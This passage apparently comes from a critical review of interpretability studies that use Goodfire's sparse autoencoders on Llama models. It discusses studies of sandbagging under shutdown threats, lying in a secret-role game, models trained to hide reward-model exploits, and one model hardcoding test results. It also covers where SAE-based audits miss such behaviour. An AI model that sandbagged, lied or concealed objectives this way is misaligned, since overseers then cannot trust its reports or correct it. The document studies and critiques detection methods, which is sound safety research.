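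In the check on 20 new questions, ablating all 26 features reduced successful recoveries from 5.0% to 3.8% of responses, a relative drop of 24%. This is weaker than the reductions of 30% to 45% that McKenzie and colleagues describe. With about 240 responses in each group, the drop is from 12 recoveries to 9.

The researchers also steered the 70B model at layer 33 with directions the SAE had learned at layer 50. They say this gave higher-quality results and more interpretable recoveries, perhaps because it left the model more layers to correct the disturbance. They acknowledge that choosing a layer because it gave favourable results could introduce bias. They also call this mismatch between layers a limitation of the available SAEs, but they could have steered at layer 50.

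A direction from layer 50 may not mean the same thing at layer 33, so 3.8% is not an estimate of how often the model resists ordinary use of Goodfire's SAE. The layer choice also makes the two models harder to compare, because 46 layers followed the intervention in the 70B model and only 12 in the 8B. In a control, directions built from Wikipedia articles at the steering layer, without an SAE, gave a recovery rate of 3.6% in 278 responses, so recovery doesn't depend on taking directions from layer 50.

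McKenzie and colleagues don't name a separate layer for the ablations, and their equations use the same layer symbol for steering and ablating. An ablation at layer 50 would be standard. At layer 33, the encoder would receive activations unlike those it was trained on, so it would be unclear what the ablation removed. Readers can check their public code for the layer used.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

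In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used Goodfire's 70B SAE to study when a model claims to be conscious. They prompted the model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and requested an honest answer. In each trial they steered two to four features with labels about deception or roleplay, at strengths of −0.6 to −0.4 to suppress them or 0.4 to 0.6 to amplify them.

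The model claimed consciousness in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 trials with them amplified. The researchers also tested the model under both interventions on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It answered 44% of the questions truthfully under suppression and 20% under amplification.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were roleplay, amplifying roleplay features should have made them more common. They write that the result, taken at face value, implies that the model may be roleplaying its denials, but they don't conclude that the model is conscious. They read the TruthfulQA scores as a sign that the features govern honesty in general.

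Berg and colleagues ran the same interventions after three control prompts: one about Roman history, one asking for ideas about consciousness, and one with no introduction. The model never claimed experience after any of them, whether the features were suppressed or amplified. This counts against the objection that suppression makes the model answer yes to everything. They also used violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts to test whether steering merely loosens safety training. They report no systematic effect, but on a five-point scale, mean scores were lower under suppression than under amplification for both toxicity (1.00 and 2.05) and political bias (1.35 and 1.90). With 20 trials per topic these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that the features affect more than honesty.

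The main weakness is that the comparison has two steered conditions and no unsteered one. Berg and colleagues report no unsteered rate for the pooled experiment, no unsteered TruthfulQA score and no results for random features. If the focusing prompt alone produced claims in 90% of trials, suppression would have done almost nothing. The TruthfulQA score of 0.44 might also be lower than the model's unsteered score.

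Amplification may also have damaged factual recall without making the model less honest. In the pirate demonstration, setting one feature to 0.6 made the model get the size of a galaxy wrong, and this experiment steered up to four features at once. The negative settings are also a problem because they push the model away from deception-related directions even on tokens where it was representing no deception.

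Berg and colleagues note that the model could also be imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay, in which case roleplay features would not reveal it. They also can't rule out that suppression partly undoes training to deny consciousness. Comparing the chat model with its base version would help test this. No independent replication of the 96% and 16% figures appears to have been published.

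A follow-up on a different subject, *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026), gives some reason to distrust features chosen by label. Berg and Lulla used the company AE Studio's interface to steer Llama-3.3-70B towards manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits. They don't name the SAE's maker. They compared three features found by searching labels with three found by contrasting answers from a dark and a kind persona. Scores in the first two rows are on a scale from 1 to 5.

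| Measure | Unsteered | Label search, +0.4 | Contrast, +0.4 | Contrast, −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported dark traits | 2.56 | 2.96 | 3.31 | 2.51 |
| Dark choices in 12 everyday scenarios | 1.38 | 1.33 | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| Harm endorsed in low-benefit moral dilemmas | 20% | 46% | 48% | 40% |

Berg and Lulla conclude that steering with features chosen by label changed what the model reported about itself but not how it behaved. If that also holds for the deception features, a change in claims of consciousness need not reflect a change in anything else. The moral dilemma results complicate this conclusion, because label-chosen features raised harm endorsement almost as much as the contrast features did, and so did steering the contrast features in the opposite direction. General disruption of the model could produce this pattern, and Berg and Lulla report no random-feature control to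 test for this.

They also found that steering had no effect on how the model played a game in which it could lie for gain. But a prompt telling the model to be deeply Machiavellian had no effect either, so the game may not be sensitive enough to detect an effect.

### Restoring withheld performance

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering could undo it. The blog post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* gives the full list of features. Llama-3.3-70B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and normally got 58.6% right. When the prompt told the model to answer wrongly and warned that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, accuracy fell to 15.6%.

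The researchers then steered the sandbagging model with 15 features, one at a time, at −1.0, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. Five had labels related to deception or testing, five to expertise or following instructions, and five were meant to be unrelated. The measure was the share of lost accuracy that steering restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

Lowering a supposedly unrelated feature, "Random selection probability word problems", gave the highest recovery, 26.3%. Lowering a feature for intentionally misrepresenting one's abilities gave the second highest, 24.7%. Raising a feature for Japanese emoticons gave 21.8%. For comparison, adding a sentence or two to the prompt saying that the model was in real use and needn't worry about a shutdown restored 83.3%.

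The best recovery corresponds to an accuracy of 26.9%, and the emoticon feature's recovery to 25.0%. WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing also gets 25% right, which is a recovery of 21.9% under the formula. With 1,000 questions, 26.9% is within the normal range for guessing. Steering may have stopped the model from deliberately picking wrong answers without restoring any of its knowledge.

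The experiment also lacks a comparison with random vectors of the same length at layer 50. The five unrelated features are a partial substitute, and one of them did best. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* includes a similar control, in which ablating 200 selected features had an effect four to eight standard deviations away from that of ablating random sets of 200. Counting how often the steered model chose each letter would also help in the sandbagging test, since a model that always answers "A" would score about 25% too.

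## Using the features to analyse text and audit models

Features are also useful without changing them. Comparing which features are active in different texts, or in different versions of a model, can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for.

### From tokens to texts

A 500-token answer produces 500 lists of active features, one for each token, so the first step is to combine them into one. Jiang and colleagues take each feature's maximum over all the tokens. For a customer-service reply of four tokens and a dictionary of three features, this might give:

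| Feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Refunds | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| French text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reply becomes the vector (3.2, 4.4, 0), or (1, 1, 0) if we record only whether each feature is present. In a 400-token reply with the same single apology, the maximum would still be 3.2 but the mean would fall to 0.008. The maximum preserves brief events, but it is sensitive to text length. A feature active at random on one token in 1,000 would appear in about 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts.

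The texts can come from any model or person, because Llama only has to read them, so researchers can study the answers of a model whose weights are private. The features describe how Llama represents the text, and researchers can't use them to learn more about the other model's internal state than the text itself contains. That would require activations from the other model.

### Comparing collections of text

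Jiang and colleagues tested the 70B SAE on four tasks: finding differences between datasets, finding correlations, clustering and retrieval.

To compare datasets, they calculate the share of texts in which each feature is active and look for the features whose shares differ most between datasets. They first tested this on film descriptions from known genres and on answers that one model had written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related feature and 0 for an unrelated one. The average scores were 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. Some of the credit went to indirect matches, such as a feature for transitions in educational question-and-answer text when the true difference was an "organized" tone.

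They then compared chat models' answers to 1,000 prompts. A language model relabelled the top 200 features and summarised them as up to ten hypotheses, and a judge model checked each hypothesis against every answer. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other frontier models, and invited further interaction 46 points more often. As a baseline, a language model read the answers side by side and listed the differences. This baseline used two to eight times as many tokens and found smaller differences on average. The SAE saves the most tokens when there are many models to compare, because it encodes each answer only once.

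A better baseline removes much of this advantage. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, adapted the SAE method and compared it with an improved language-model pipeline on three pairs of models. The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts, but the SAE hypotheses were more literal. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language-model pipeline described "tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method picked out the pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model pipeline detected that one fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Neither method discovered that another model had been trained to assume its user was female, because this almost never showed in that model's answers.

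Finding correlations may suit SAEs better, since the number of possible pairs is enormous. Jiang and colleagues look for features that often occur in the same texts but have dissimilar labels, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". They planted ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary documents. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model given the same documents sometimes missed them, depending on the order of the documents.

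The same method uncovered a quirk in Tulu-3, an open chat model built on Llama-3.1-8B. In 10,000 of its training examples, features for maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompts correlated with features for hope in the answers, because answers to maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had missed this correlation. Jiang and colleagues used new prompts to confirm that Tulu-3 had learned to produce the phrase, especially when a maths problem had several parts and involved a character. Some coding problems with these properties also triggered it, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it.

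For clustering, a user can keep only the features whose labels match a topic of interest. Ordinary embeddings (vectors that represent a text's overall meaning) grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems by subject, such as money or time. Features related to reasoning grouped them by style, such as solutions that proceed with "First" and "Then", but these groups were less distinct. Given only the cluster descriptions, a language model assigned 55% to 75% of the texts in the three style clusters to the correct cluster, compared with over 90% for two of the three clusters from ordinary embeddings.

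Retrieval also starts from labels. It finds features whose labels match a query, then ranks texts by how active those features are. Jiang and colleagues tested both Goodfire SAEs on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each. SAE retrieval generally matched or beat the alternatives, including embedding search with queries expanded by a language model. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. Combining the SAE with the best embedding method worked better than either alone.

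The SAEs did best on chat answers, reasoning traces and general documents, and less well on biology abstracts and short stories. Jiang and colleagues point out that the first three resemble the chats the SAEs were trained on. Relabelling every feature with examples from similar text improved retrieval, so results with the existing labels may understate what the features can do. Running a 70B model over every text takes more compute than an ordinary embedding, and Goodfire's interface limited the study to texts under 2,048 tokens.

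### Classifying texts

When a researcher already knows what to look for, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the residual stream, is a strong alternative to an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that on Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than baseline probes, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The experiment used a *Llama Scope* SAE with about 128,000 features. If wider SAEs are better for classification, as Goodfire believes, its own narrower ones are unlikely to outperform the probes.

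Bohacek and colleagues used the 8B SAE to detect sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. For each prompt, a model rewrote a neutral answer three times to be progressively more sycophantic and three times to be progressively less so. The researchers kept the features whose average activation never fell as the rewrites moved away from neutral in one direction. A feature with averages of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.4 would fail because of the drop in the middle, even though it ends much higher than it starts. The filter is fairly loose, since four unrelated averages would be in rising order one time in 24. If all 65,536 features were active, about 2,700 would pass by chance in each direction.

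The classifiers then labelled answers as rejecting, neutral or sycophantic. The table shows their accuracy in percent on the original type of prompt and on three new types.

| Method | Original | Non-US policy | Office | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, with examples | 54.8 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 86.8 |
| All SAE features, logistic regression | 98.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| All SAE features, support vector machine | 90.0 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
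| Filtered features, logistic regression | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Filtered features, support vector machine | 98.3 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The gap between the judge and the classifiers is partly due to how the correct labels were defined. Each answer's label was its level of rewriting, but a separate check gave the "neutral" answers an average sycophancy score of 6.0 on a scale from −10 to 10. A judge that called all of them sycophantic and got everything else right would score only 67%.

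The filter seems to help on new types of prompt, though not with every classifier. All the classifiers' scores on the new types are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 answers per type. If so, the filter's effect ranges from one more mistake to seven fewer. A probe on the raw layer-19 activations reached 95.2% in cross-validation. That test differs slightly, but such a high score leaves little room for the SAE to improve accuracy.

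The SAE makes it easier to see what the classifier has learned. Total activation of the filtered features had a correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery, but only 0.03 each with agreeing with the user's beliefs and with failing to correct false assumptions. Random features correlated more strongly with the last two. The texts that activate the filtered features most strongly include greetings such as "Dearest Supreme Being". The classifier therefore detects extravagant praise, and may miss a polite answer that endorses a user's mistake.

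Bohacek and colleagues also steered with these features and scored the answers to 50 prompts for sycophancy from 0 to 1. Setting all the sycophancy features to zero gave 0.33, the same score as the better of two prompts asking the model not to be sycophantic. Steering with directions from raw activations gave 0.43. But 0.33 was the lowest score among ten variants, which ranged up to 0.48, so some of the improvement over raw activations may be luck.

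The researchers say they used layer 19 because no other layer had a public SAE. In their appendix, they correctly limit this claim to Goodfire's SAEs. Arditi's set includes SAEs for other layers, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used his layer-27 SAE in a study of malicious-prompt classifiers.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used the 8B SAE on a harder problem, predicting a clinical trial's outcome from its written protocol. One language model named 11,082 features, and a second tested each name by using it to identify new passages on which the feature was active. Only 1,772 names (16%) passed a strict threshold. Shen then fitted a probe to 6,000 past trials, using only the presence or absence of these named features. For each new trial, a language model received the names of the relevant features and how past trials with those features had tended to end. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which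 guessing scores 50%.

| Outcome to predict | Language model alone | SAE probe alone | Language model with SAE evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completion | 61.0 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Serious adverse events | 66.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| Duration | 66.0 | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| Sample size | 57.2 | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| Patient dropout | 52.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 |

The baseline in the first column is easy to beat, because the unaided model had no data on past trials. Giving it the feature names without the statistics did not help, and reversing the statistics made it perform worse than before. Most of the improvement therefore comes from past outcomes, and the combination clearly beats the probe on only the first two tasks. The SAE's particular contribution is making the evidence readable to people. When Shen fitted the same probe to ordinary neurons or a random dictionary, the share of features that could be named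 fell by about half.

### Looking for deception

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, placed 38 models in a game where a player with a secret role can win by lying about it. Every model lied at least once. The researchers then ran three tests with different SAEs:

| Test | SAE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are "deception" features active during lies? | Gemma Scope, Google's SAEs for its Gemma models | Mostly not |
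| Does steering with such features stop the lies? | Goodfire's 70B SAE | No |
| Do activations differ between two kinds of answer to insider-trading prompts? | Goodfire's 8B SAE with labels and 70B SAE without | Yes, in plots |

The often-repeated finding that deception features stay inactive during lies therefore doesn't come from Goodfire's SAEs. The paper calls the tool in the second test "LlamaScope", but the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B through Goodfire's dashboard and didn't use the unrelated Llama Scope SAEs.

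In the steering test, the researchers set over 100 deception-related features to their lowest and highest settings. The model still claimed to be a "Snail" when its secret role was "Slugmaster". A feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the tool was working. The lies may be hard to suppress because the game's instructions told players to be ruthless and care only about winning. If the researchers lowered the features one at a time, near-duplicate features could also have compensated. The result is still a reason to be cautious about feature labels, especially as Berg and colleagues found that features with similar labels strongly affected claims of consciousness.

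The insider-trading test compared answers in which the model carried out an illegal trade with answers in which it refused. These answers differ in compliance, but not necessarily in honesty, because the model can carry out a trade without lying. The most distinctive features in the 8B SAE had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", which could simply reflect the contents of a trading order. DeLeeuw and colleagues show the separation between the two groups of answers in heatmaps and two-dimensional plots of 149 prompts, but a classifier's accuracy on new prompts would be stronger evidence.

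### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

A fairer test of auditing uses a model whose hidden aim is already known. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, it learned to recommend films and add unnecessary decimal places. Further training taught it to hide this aim, and automated questioning then almost never got it to admit this aim.

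The researchers added up each feature's activations on the token that introduces the assistant's reply and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of them, feature 30277, was active where the model recommended films, added decimals or followed other learned biases, and on the training documents that described those biases. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers already knew the secret when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't.

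An independent follow-up posted on a forum in 2026 compared 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, where one answer hid the objective and the other admitted it. The post reports that 43 features passed a significance threshold of about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$, which corrects for testing all 65,536 features. Averaging over whole conversations removed the signal, perhaps because the two conversations in each pair are identical until the final answer.

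The analysis has several errors. One of the listed features has a p-value of $4.47 \times 10^{-6}$, which misses the threshold. The post describes paired tests, but the code runs unpaired ones. The code also counts differences in either direction, although the post says all 43 features are stronger during concealment. Finally, the code averages the residual stream over the answer before encoding it. Because ReLU sets negative values to zero, this can erase a feature that is strongly active on only a few tokens.

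Running the same answers through the original Llama as a control was the most useful part. Feature 53054, which responds to phrases such as "That's an excellent question", showed half as large a difference there as in the trained model. Another feature showed a larger difference in the original model than in the trained one, so both features are at least partly responding to the wording. Feature 33404 showed a difference only in the trained model, which makes it a better candidate for a trace of the hidden objective. But the method needs examples of concealment and confession, which an auditor who doesn't know the objective wouldn't have.

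Anyone repeating such work should also check the local setup, because results from Ember, Goodfire's hosted interface, may not carry over exactly to the downloaded weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) ran the 70B SAE on two models trained to underperform deliberately. On single conversations, the most active features in its local run overlapped by only 50% to 80% with those from Ember. The paper also estimates that about 5.5% of the dictionary's features, or some 3,600, are dead, which could account for most of the 4,015 features without labels.

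*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, covering 14 hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another model to generate many varied prompts and reached 51.6% to 58.0%. Goodfire's 70B SAE gave little benefit on any type of target.

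The SAE did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. With two of the prompting tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

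A stronger agent might follow up such clues better. The tool was also limited because it took its features from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts touched on a behaviour, the SAE may have produced no relevant features.
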